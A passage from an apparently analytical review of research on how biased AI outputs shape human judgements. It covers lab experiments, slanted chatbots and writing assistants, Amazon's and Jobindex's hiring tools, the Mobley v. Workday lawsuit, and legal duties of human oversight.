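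Another 50 people first did the task alone and then did 300 trials with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, an average of 56.3% of their first answers, given before they saw its answer on that set, were "more sad". That share rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50.

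Glickman and Sharot describe this as an increase in people's initial bias. For these participants it was closer to a new bias, because their own slight tendency towards "more sad" had disappeared with practice before they started receiving the network's answers. The experiment shows that advice on earlier cases affected judgements of later ones. It does not show how long the effect would have lasted without the advice, because participants never stopped receiving it.

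### Human partners and false labels

People also influence one another, so Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants. Fifty people saw the first group's answers to 100 sets and then judged ten new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group. When another group worked with these answers instead of the network's, their bias did not measurably increase.

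Two more groups received a false description of their partner. One saw the network's answers but believed a person had given them, and the other saw people's answers but believed an AI had given them. The table shows the rise in "more sad" answers compared with when each group answered alone, and how often participants changed their answer when their partner disagreed.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | Changed answer after disagreement |
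|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | People | 0.9 (could be chance) | 11.3% |

Whether people changed their answer after a disagreement depended more on who they believed had disagreed with them than on who actually had. When they thought it was an AI, they changed their answer about a third of the time, regardless of the actual source. The bias in their first answers depended more clearly on the actual source, though believing they were dealing with an AI also increased it over time.

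The network favoured "more sad" by 15 points and the human partners by only about 5, and the network was also more consistent, so the comparison does not show that human partners are harmless. Among people who mistook the network for a person, bias still rose by 3.9 points, which suggests that a human colleague with an equally strong and consistent bias might have a similar effect.

### Accurate advice also teaches

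In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight to give the program's estimate before seeing it.

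The biased program shifted people's own estimates to the right by about 2 points. The program with random errors was just as inaccurate but caused no reliable shift. With the accurate program, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Effects were larger in two follow-ups, each with 50 people who used only one program for longer. The biased program shifted estimates by 5.0 points, and the accurate one reduced error by 3.6 points. Each program showed people an answer after every trial, and they learned from these answers whether or not they were correct.

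Afterwards, participants said that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had equally large effects, and conclude that participants were unaware of how much the biased program had affected them. But the calculation compares a shift to the right with a reduction in error, so its result depends on how one is converted into the other. Participants may also have thought they were being asked which program they had chosen to rely on.

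Judgements about dots and sadness are far from stereotypes. Glickman and Sharot also ran a controlled supplementary experiment on judgements of men's and women's performance, and they report that AI-induced bias extends to social judgements. Their main test of this used pictures from a real product.

### Pictures of people at work

Stable Diffusion is a widely used program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men. In the United States, men of any ethnicity make up only 44.3% of financial managers.

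Participants first saw six real faces at a time, a man and a woman each from White, Asian and Black groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then watched 100 sets of three Stable Diffusion pictures, each for a second and a half, and repeated the first task. The share of their choices that went to White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group of 50 who watched abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. A follow-up with slight changes to the task gave the same result.

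People chose after the pictures were gone, so this effect outlasted the exposure, at least briefly. But the researchers had told participants that the pictures showed financial managers just before asking them who looked like one. Some may have learned how Stable Diffusion depicts managers without changing their minds about real ones.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants looked at six pictures of people in a job, such as accountant or tailor, then answered four questions, such as what percentage of people in that job in the United States are men. Pictures from a standard version of Stable Diffusion increased bias on three of the questions, compared with seeing no AI pictures. A version designed to show a wider range of people reduced bias on all four. Search engines had similar effects before image generators existed. The World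 Economic Forum (2022) describes an experiment in which people thought a "peruker", or wigmaker, was more likely to be a man, but changed their minds after seeing search results with about as many women as men. Few people have firm beliefs about wigmakers, so those beliefs are probably easy to change.

A larger set of studies found no such increase. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) had 1,881 people take part in a simulated session with an image generator. Some saw mostly men in jobs such as physicist, some saw equal numbers of men and women, and others saw the stereotype reversed. Participants then took an Implicit Association Test on gender and brilliance. Stereotyped pictures did not raise bias above that of people who had seen only objects such as DVDs, but pictures that reversed the stereotype lowered it.

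Both results can be right. Glickman and Sharot asked about the same job that people had just seen in 300 pictures, while Sim and colleagues measured a broader association that was already strong in people who had seen no pictures of workers. Another picture of a male physicist adds little to what such people have seen all their lives, but a picture of a female physicist shows them something less familiar. On this evidence, AI pictures can change whom people imagine in a particular job, but it is doubtful that a short session makes a familiar stereotype much stronger.

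The finding that pictures reversing the stereotype reduce bias is also of limited use, because less than 5% of the people Sim and colleagues asked preferred such pictures. Most wanted pictures that matched the real workforce or came closer to an even balance.

### Advice against the stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested both directions with first impressions of strangers. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose words that fitted each person's character. Other people had already rated how strongly each word was associated with men or women. A participant's bias was the difference between the average ratings of the words they chose for men and for women.

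Every participant judged 24 faces alone and then 24 new ones with advice that supposedly came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers prepared the advice themselves by highlighting two of the six words on the screen. In the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person around three words that the researchers supplied. None of the advice was based on the photographs.

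Participants working alone chose somewhat stereotyped words. Advice that matched the stereotype increased this bias in all four experiments, and advice that contradicted the stereotype reversed the bias, so that people chose more "male" words for women than for men.

Allan and colleagues then compared the bias in people's choices with the bias in the advice. In the first experiment, people's choices showed 37% of the bias in stereotyped advice but only 21% of the bias in reversed advice. In the second, the figures were 46% and 29%. With GPT-3.5's descriptions the gaps were smaller (51% and 45% in one experiment, 51% and 40% in the other), and either gap could be due to chance. Allan and colleagues conclude that people adopt advice against a stereotype less readily, but that an explanation in ordinary language makes it more persuasive.

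Part of that gap may arise because people already had a bias of their own, which reversed advice had to cancel before it could create the opposite one. If people give the advice a weight of 0.375 whichever way it points, and their own bias is 13.6% as strong as the bias in the advice, the mixture formula from the hiring experiments gives 0.625 × 13.6 + 0.375 × 100 = 46% with stereotyped advice. With reversed advice it gives 0.625 × 13.6 − 0.375 × 100 = −29%, where the minus sign marks a bias in the opposite direction. These figures match the results of the second experiment, even though the advice has the same weight in both calculations.

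The results for men gave better evidence of resistance. For women, participants accepted "male" and "female" words about equally often, but for men they accepted "female" words less often than "male" ones. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have challenged stereotypes about women more than those about men.

The experiments ended while people were still receiving advice, so, like the hiring experiments, they measured only the advice's immediate influence. They can't show whether anyone kept the stronger stereotype or the reversed one. The effect of neutral advice is also uncertain, because it removed people's bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 was free to reword the traits.

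### Chatbots and writing assistants with opinions

Political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, and people may hold them more firmly than a judgement about dots. Jillian Fisher and colleagues noted in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) that earlier studies had often used fixed texts and impersonal tasks. Fisher's team therefore let people talk with a chatbot about politics. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes the results, which the team presented at a computational linguistics conference that year.

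The 299 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, each talked with a neutral, liberal or conservative version of the same model. The researchers made the slanted versions by adding a hidden instruction to every message, such as to respond "as a radical left U.S. Democrat". Participants first discussed obscure subjects, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, and tended to move towards the chatbot's side. Support for a conservative policy rose among Democrats who talked with the conservative version and fell among those who talked with the liberal one.

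Participants then divided a city's budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, discussed it with the chatbot and divided it again. The effects were larger in this task. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education and gave more to veterans and public safety, while Republicans with the liberal one gave more to education and welfare and cut public safety. The conservative version framed the choice around security and the liberal one around fairness, but neither used persuasive techniques more often than the neutral version.

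Users can be right to change their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who has never heard of the Lacey Act and learns three good points against it has a reason to like it less. But a slanted chatbot favours one side's points, and the researchers had not told participants that theirs might be slanted. An ordinary chatbot would be less one-sided than one instructed to answer as a radical, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the effects of everyday products.

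A writing assistant can influence people's views without discussing the topic with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a language-model assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also shifted towards that side, which suggests that they had not accepted suggestions only to save effort.

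Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University tested the effect on more topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, fracking and genetically modified food, so the effect also occurs on questions on which many people have a view. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reproduces its abstract.

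Participants took these surveys right after writing. People like to seem consistent, so someone who has just written that fracking is safe may report that opinion in the survey but not hold it the next day. Petrova notes that Fisher's team also measured only immediate effects.

### Whether noticing the bias or being warned helps

Many participants in these studies noticed the AI's errors or slant. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper, 58% of those who worked with the AI in one experiment spotted errors in its advice, as did about 81% of participants in the next. Roughly half of the people who talked with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but it influenced them as much as it did the rest. Those who noticed may have had more extreme conversations, which could hide some protective effect of noticing. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

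Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings with the tissue samples. In the first experiment, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the second and third, they gave some participants a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors after it stopped |
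|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In each experiment, people who had been told about the AI's errors made fewer of their own, but some of the differences are uncertain. In the first experiment, the only clear difference was between people told "20% wrong" and people given no information, and it appeared only in the later part of the work with the AI. People's errors did not differ reliably between the two ways of stating the same accuracy figure. In the second experiment, the warning had a clear overall benefit. In the third, it had almost no effect while the AI was giving advice.

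Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning in the third experiment helped people once the AI was off. People who had received the warning then did not differ reliably from those who had never had advice, while people who had not received it did. But the direct comparison between the warned group (15%) and the unwarned group (24%) was not statistically significant either. The difference went in the same direction in all three experiments, so the warnings probably had some benefit, but they did not reliably reduce the tendency to sort ambiguous samples the AI's way.

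Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the writing assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning prevented the shift in attitudes, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the study, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias.

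The difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone who doubts the AI's diagnosis can look at the picture again and see which colour is in the majority, but someone who doubts wording the AI suggests about the death penalty has no comparable check and doesn't know how far to move their opinion back. Recruiters are in between, since they can reread a CV but can't look up which applicant would do the job best.

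### One turn of the loop

Glickman and Sharot warn of a snowball effect in which small errors of judgement become much larger. They cite estimates that Stable Diffusion has 10 million users and that 15 billion AI-made images circulate online. Their experiment measured one round of this process. A network trained on the answers of people with a bias of 3 points had a bias of 15, and it gave other people a bias of 6. They did not train a second network on those people's answers to test whether the bias would keep growing.

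A rough calculation shows what a second turn would depend on. Suppose a machine multiplies the bias in its data by k, and people then take on a share r of the machine's bias. After one turn,

new bias = k × r × old bias

In the face experiment, k was about 15.3 / 3.1 = 5 and r was about 6.4 / 15.3 = 0.42, so each turn would multiply the bias by about 2.1. If k and r stayed the same, people's bias would grow from 3 points to 6, then to 13, and keep growing until it neared the maximum of 50.

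With other numbers from the same study, the bias would not grow. When the training answers were correct apart from the added 3%, k was 1, and with the same r the bias would shrink from 3 points to 1.3 and then to 0.5. In the longer experiment with the dots, people took on only about a fifth of the program's bias. With a k of 5, the product of k and r is then about 1, so the bias would stay about the same. The bias therefore grows only if the data are noisy enough for the machine to exaggerate it and people take on enough of the result. Neither k nor r is likely to stay constant outside the laboratory, where developers mix data from many sources and people also learn from colleagues and their own experience.

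An AI system's bias can also enter the training data of later systems without changing anyone's mind. In Wilson's experiment, people followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs. If an employer trained a new program on such shortlists, the program would learn nearly the same bias, even if every recruiter judged fairly again once the advice stopped. The posts that people wrote with Jakesch's assistant could have the same effect if a developer collected them from the web, whatever the writers believed a week later. Whether anyone labels the data as AI-assisted therefore matters more for this kind of loop than how long the bias lasts in people's minds.

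Correct answers would break either kind of loop, as they did for the network trained on the true balance of sad and happy faces. Those answers exist because researchers blended the faces from sad and happy photographs. But for job applicants there are mostly just the opinions of earlier recruiters, which are noisy in the way that made the network exaggerate.

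## Records of AI in real hiring

In 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building software to read CVs and give each applicant one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew it. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The models looked for patterns in ten years of applications, most of them from men.

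By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring models did not treat men and women equally when rating candidates for technical jobs. The models marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants had, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs like "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon edited the models to ignore some of these terms, but they used 50,000 terms, and many of the others could also put women at a disadvantage.

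Dastin's sources said Amazon dropped the project not only because of sexism, the reason people often cite, but also because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. No record of what those recruiters then decided has become public, so it is unclear whether the tool kept any woman from getting a job.

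### Recruiters and a recommender in Denmark

A record of AI in real hiring exists for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can look through or skip. The recommender compares the text of the job advertisement with that of each CV and predicts how well they match. Jobindex trained it on candidates' past replies to recruiters.

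Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. They contacted about 23 people per job, or 1.35 million in total. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where it was missing. The method was almost always right when tested, though it assigned no gender to about one person in twenty.

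The table gives the demographic parity ratio, here a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's. For each job, the "top picks" are the highest-ranked names on the list, equal in number to the people the recruiter contacted. They show whom Jobindex would have contacted if it had let the software choose.

| Candidates | Recruiters alone | Recommender, all jobs | Jobs where recruiters looked at the list |
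|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 recommended | – | 0.642 | 0.659 |
| Top picks | – | 0.699 | 0.710 |
| Viewed by the recruiter | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
| Opened by the recruiter | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | – | 0.854 |

With equal numbers of men and women in the database, the software alone would have contacted 70 women for every 100 men. Recruiters who skipped the list contacted 81 women for every 100 men, and those who looked at it contacted 85.

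Kaya and Bogers then divided the last group by where the recruiters had found people. The ratio was 0.791 for people they picked from the list and 0.876 for people they found afterwards by searching the database themselves. The combined ratio was 0.854, so only about a quarter of the people contacted can have come from the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts" and that seeing the recommendations first makes the later searches fairer, though they don't know how it would do so.

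### Whether looking at the list helped

Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, and the choice was not random. It often depended on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in. If they tended to look when a job suited many of the women in the database, the ratio would be higher for those jobs even if the list had no effect.

The paper's own figures suggest that something like this happened. The recommender produced a list for every job, whether or not anyone looked at it. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.699 over all jobs and 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked. If the overall figure is roughly an average of the two kinds of job, weighted by their numbers, the ratio for the skipped jobs was

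(58,765 × 0.699 − 37,070 × 0.710) / 21,695 ≈ 0.68

So the ratio was already about 0.03 higher for the jobs where recruiters would later search, before they had done anything. The same calculation for the full lists of 100 gives a difference of about 0.05. Kaya and Bogers credit the combination with an advantage of 0.854 − 0.813 = 0.041. (In the text they give it as 0.063, but that is the gap between the later searches and recruiters alone.) These estimates are rough, but the choice of jobs could account for most or all of the advantage.

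The measure is sensitive to the choice of jobs because it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, in every trade. Kaya and Bogers call it conditional, but they explain that with the whole database as the baseline it is ordinary demographic parity. A recruiter who spends the month filling plumbing jobs will get a low ratio even if she treats male and female plumbers alike. But the mix of jobs doesn't fully explain the shortage of women. When the researchers compared people within the same line of work, women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 categories. Female electricians were contacted at 0.59 times the rate of male ones, and women in childcare at 0.73 times the rate of men, although women supplied 64% of the childcare CVs. Among executives, women were contacted at 1.39 times the rate of men.

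The high figure for the later searches may also be partly misleading. Suppose a recruiter would contact the same 11 men and 9 women with or without the list. If 6 of the men and 4 of the women are on it, the recruiter contacts those ten first and then finds the other 5 men and 5 women by searching. The search looks balanced only because the list had already supplied more of the men.

Comparing results within the same jobs avoids the problem of choice. In jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 among its top picks, 0.791 among the people recruiters took from it, and 0.854 among everyone they contacted. Some of the increase from 0.710 to 0.791 might come from recruiters picking near the top of the list, where it was less skewed. The recruiters still ended up with a fairer selection than the software offered, and there is no sign that the list made their choices worse.

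Parity also improved over the 27 months in the jobs where recruiters looked at the recommender's list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the recommender's strengths and weaknesses. But its top picks also became fairer, though nobody had retrained it, so at least part of the improvement probably came from changes in the CVs or the vacancies.

Contacting more women did not seem to make the matches worse. Jobs with a higher ratio had very slightly more positive replies from candidates, with a correlation of 0.067. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, so the record ends at the invitation. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data.

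### Copying in the laboratory but not in Denmark

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people gave severely biased advice a weight of roughly 0.8, where 1 would mean copying it. If Jobindex's recruiters had given the recommender's list the same weight, their ratio would have fallen from 0.813 to 0.73, but it was actually 0.854. With equal numbers of men and women in the database, a ratio of 0.813 means that 44.8% of the people contacted are women, and the recommender's 0.710 means 41.5%. A weight of 0.8 on the list therefore gives 0.2 × 44.8 + 0.8 × 41.5 = 42.2%, or a ratio of 0.73.

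This calculation also shows that the recommender had little bias for recruiters to copy. Its selection was only about 3 percentage points less female than the recruiters' own, whereas Wilson's severe advice was completely one-sided. A gap of 3 points would have been too small to detect in an experiment with 528 people. The laboratory result may therefore hold for software more skewed than Jobindex's. The Danish data can't rule that out, because they cover only one recommender with one degree of skew.

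Jobindex hides names, photographs, birth dates and gender in its search results, while Wilson's participants saw names and memberships that indicated race. Masking may well have kept the recruiters' own stereotypes out of their choices, but it can't explain why they departed from the software's skewed ranking. A recruiter can copy a skewed list without knowing anyone's sex, simply by contacting the first 23 people on it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were aiming for a diverse shortlist, but masking makes this harder to believe, unless they guessed people's sex from the rest of the CV. Every job in the data came after the masking began, so the study has no unmasked searches for comparison.

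Jobindex's recruiters were also professionals who did this work every day and could see how candidates responded, whereas Wilson's participants were online volunteers. The Jobindex data include no amateurs, so they can't show how much experience matters. But differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in parity between jobs, which points to something in their shared routine, such as the search engine, more than to personal skill or conscience.

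The part of that routine most likely to explain the result is that recruiters kept searching for candidates. Wilson's participants could choose only from the CVs in front of them, while recruiters at Jobindex could ignore the list and found about three quarters of the people they contacted elsewhere. The data allow a partial test of this explanation because they record where each person was found. Selection was fairer among people found by searching, but the earlier example of the 11 men and 9 women shows why that isn't decisive. Searching also can't be the whole explanation, since recruiters improved on the software's top picks even when they chose from the list.

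The time recruiters spent may also have affected the results. Women did better at each step from viewing to contacting, which Kaya and Bogers think is because recruiters looked more carefully at each step. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods, so it could test this by comparing busy months with quiet ones. The paper mentions workload only as a plausible reason why the figures vary from month to month.

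Jobindex has no information about candidates' cultural background, so it is unknown whether the same recruiters would have resisted a list skewed by ethnicity. Research on another recruitment platform, cited by Kaya and Bogers, found that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds got 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens, so professional recruiters can show that kind of bias.

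Jobindex could settle much of this by hiding the list for a random half of its jobs. The two halves would then contain the same mix of trades, so any difference in who was contacted would come from the list.

### Mobley v. Workday

Most applicants have no access to such records, and some have gone to court to get them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use its screening tools, and that every one rejected him. Some of the rejections came within hours, the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against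 him or anyone else. The rulings so far cover only which claims may go forward, who may join them and what evidence Workday must hand over.

The central legal question is whether a company that sells software can be liable for its customers' decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated advancing and rejecting applicants to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, which leaves the claim of disparate impact.

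On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people in a similar position can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this wasn't a recommendation and that employers could ignore it. Lin replied that the case didn't depend on automatic rejection, and that applicants could share a claim even if employers gave the software different weight. On this theory, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. The standard of proof at this stage was low, "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the only immediate effect was that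 people over 40 could receive notice of the case.

Lin ruled in March 2026 that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported, and in July refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 22 June, Lin let applicants from outside California use that state's law. They had alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs the tools at its California headquarters. Lin held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Lin also let one woman pursue a claim about asthma and surviving cancer. She argues that software can infer illness from employment gaps or a history of medical leave, even if no diagnosis is mentioned. A new claim about Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs raised it too late.

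The plaintiffs have had less success in getting evidence. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its own bias-testing data secret, and her ruling does not indicate what the tests found. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, says attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts say the customers own that data.

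On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would cover far more people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for the great majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also argues that employers switch on and set up the tools, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

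Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed tools and from nearly 500 that had not. But rejection is the usual result of applying for a job. According to the plaintiffs, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with a 2% chance of success on each application would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. A long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence that a tool is biased, and Workday's comparison is weak evidence that it isn't. Comparing how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications got interviews, with the tool on and with it off, would provide much stronger evidence.

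Workday denies discrimination. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep "full control and human oversight". It also said that the tools compare an applicant's qualifications with what the employer asks for, and that it has not trained them to use or identify race, age or disability. This is a stronger defence against a claim of deliberate discrimination than against one of disparate impact. Software that never sees a birth date could still mark down older people for something common on their CVs, just as Amazon's models could favour men because of the verbs the men used. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's software does this.

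### Legal duties of human oversight

Workday's defence relies on a human in the loop, but US federal law doesn't require employers to have one. The law prohibits discriminatory results whether a person or a program produces them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as Mobley has.

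The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, goes further. Since 2018, it has generally given applicants the right not to be rejected by an automated process alone. There are exceptions, such as when an applicant gives explicit consent, but the applicant can then insist that a person step in. A token reviewer may not satisfy the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to refuse a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who approves whatever the software recommends.

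The EU's AI Act treats most AI recruitment tools as high-risk and adds duties specific to them. Employers will have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Developers will have to build the tools so that those people can override the output and stay alert to automation bias, which the Act names. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

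Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI decisions in 2024 and later postponed it to 30 June 2026. Before that date, the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law lets applicants request human review of an adverse decision. However, a reviewer can rarely detect a program's bias from a single case, and neither the new law nor the AI Act requires employers to compare their recruiters' shortlists with the software's, as Kaya and Bogers did.

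## What users say about bias and trust

Human oversight of AI depends on reviewers knowing how much a program has influenced them. Researchers can ask reviewers about this, and ask applicants and ordinary users what they notice, what they count as bias and what they do about it. The answers are much weaker evidence of whether a system is biased than of what people think of it, because each person usually sees only the replies to their own requests.

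### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters about their use of generative AI, such as ChatGPT. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?", and others described the AI as a filter or a note-taker. Yet recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring sheets, and to summarise CVs and interviews. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" because it sets the criteria and selects the information before a person chooses anyone.

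One recruiter, who used an AI agent to screen CVs, said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% it approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to. Another said his company kept interview transcripts, but people rarely checked the AI's summaries against them. A director of recruitment described a team that used an AI-written scoring sheet without noticing that its seventh item didn't belong, which distorted the ranking of candidates.

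Such an item can favour a group even if the AI never ranks anyone. Suppose it allows up to 5 points for "energy", and interviewers give younger candidates 4 on average and older candidates 2. That difference would decide many close contests, yet interviewers could truthfully say that a person had awarded the points.

The interviews don't show that AI changed who got a job, because the researchers had no hiring records to check people's accounts against. Jobindex's records showed recruiters departing from the software's list, so a recruiter's sense of control may be justified when a tool only suggests names, but it is harder to justify when the tool also writes the criteria. The sample of 22 people was also small and unusual. Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, interviewed 19 of them, and found the other three through personal contacts.

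Many of the recruiters believed that AI reduced bias. A chief executive had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did well in the take-home tests. The executive hired her and concluded that it was important that ChatGPT was "not biased". This case doesn't show that ChatGPT is unbiased, because a tool that marked down older applicants, for example, could have shortlisted the same woman.

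AI may also make hiring less fair without being biased itself. The recruiters had stopped trusting CVs that looked too polished, and relied more on "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and their sense of who would suit the company's culture. Researchers have long linked judgements of cultural fit with unintended bias. Distrusting a CV also leaves more room for assumptions about the applicant's group.

### What ChatGPT's users noticed

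For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT: nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Twenty-three described some form of bias, though a few knew of it only from friends or websites. Most examples were stereotypes. One person had asked for descriptions of chief executives, and ChatGPT mentioned a woman's "beautiful dress" but a man's leadership. Some people also used "bias" to describe ChatGPT's tendency to favour older information or correct slang. A survey that asks only whether a chatbot is "biased" would therefore combine answers about several faults.

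The researchers then showed participants stories that ChatGPT had written in February 2024, using the old GPT-3.5 model. Each was about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person" doing something such as buying a car or applying for jobs. The model had written 40 stories about each kind of character. The stories about non-binary people were often about their identity, and misgendering came up 13 times. When the prompt said only "a person", ChatGPT made the character a woman in 22 stories and a man in 15, and used no pronoun in the other three.

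Reactions to the stories varied with the reader's gender. Non-binary and transgender participants often found the non-binary characters condescending or stereotyped, and one said the stories turned a person into "an object of struggle". Several women agreed, and one complained, "They're just non-binary, not a mythical creature". Most men also noticed the emphasis on identity, but two saw nothing wrong. Men described some of the stories about women as creative or nearly perfect, while women disliked how emotional and hesitant the characters were.

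One woman pointed out that female characters had to win their independence, whereas male characters started with it. She could compare them because participants read stories about each kind of character, including all four versions for the job application prompt.

People's views of accuracy differed much less. All groups said ChatGPT made mistakes on technical subjects and creative tasks, and most people thought they could spot an error if they knew the subject. Some checked answers with a search engine, but others relied on intuition or whether the wording sounded odd.

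Gaba and colleagues measured performance trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it is ethical, open and well-meaning. Men reported the most trust of both kinds. Non-binary and transgender participants objected most strongly to the stories, but they reported more performance trust than women and about the same moral trust.

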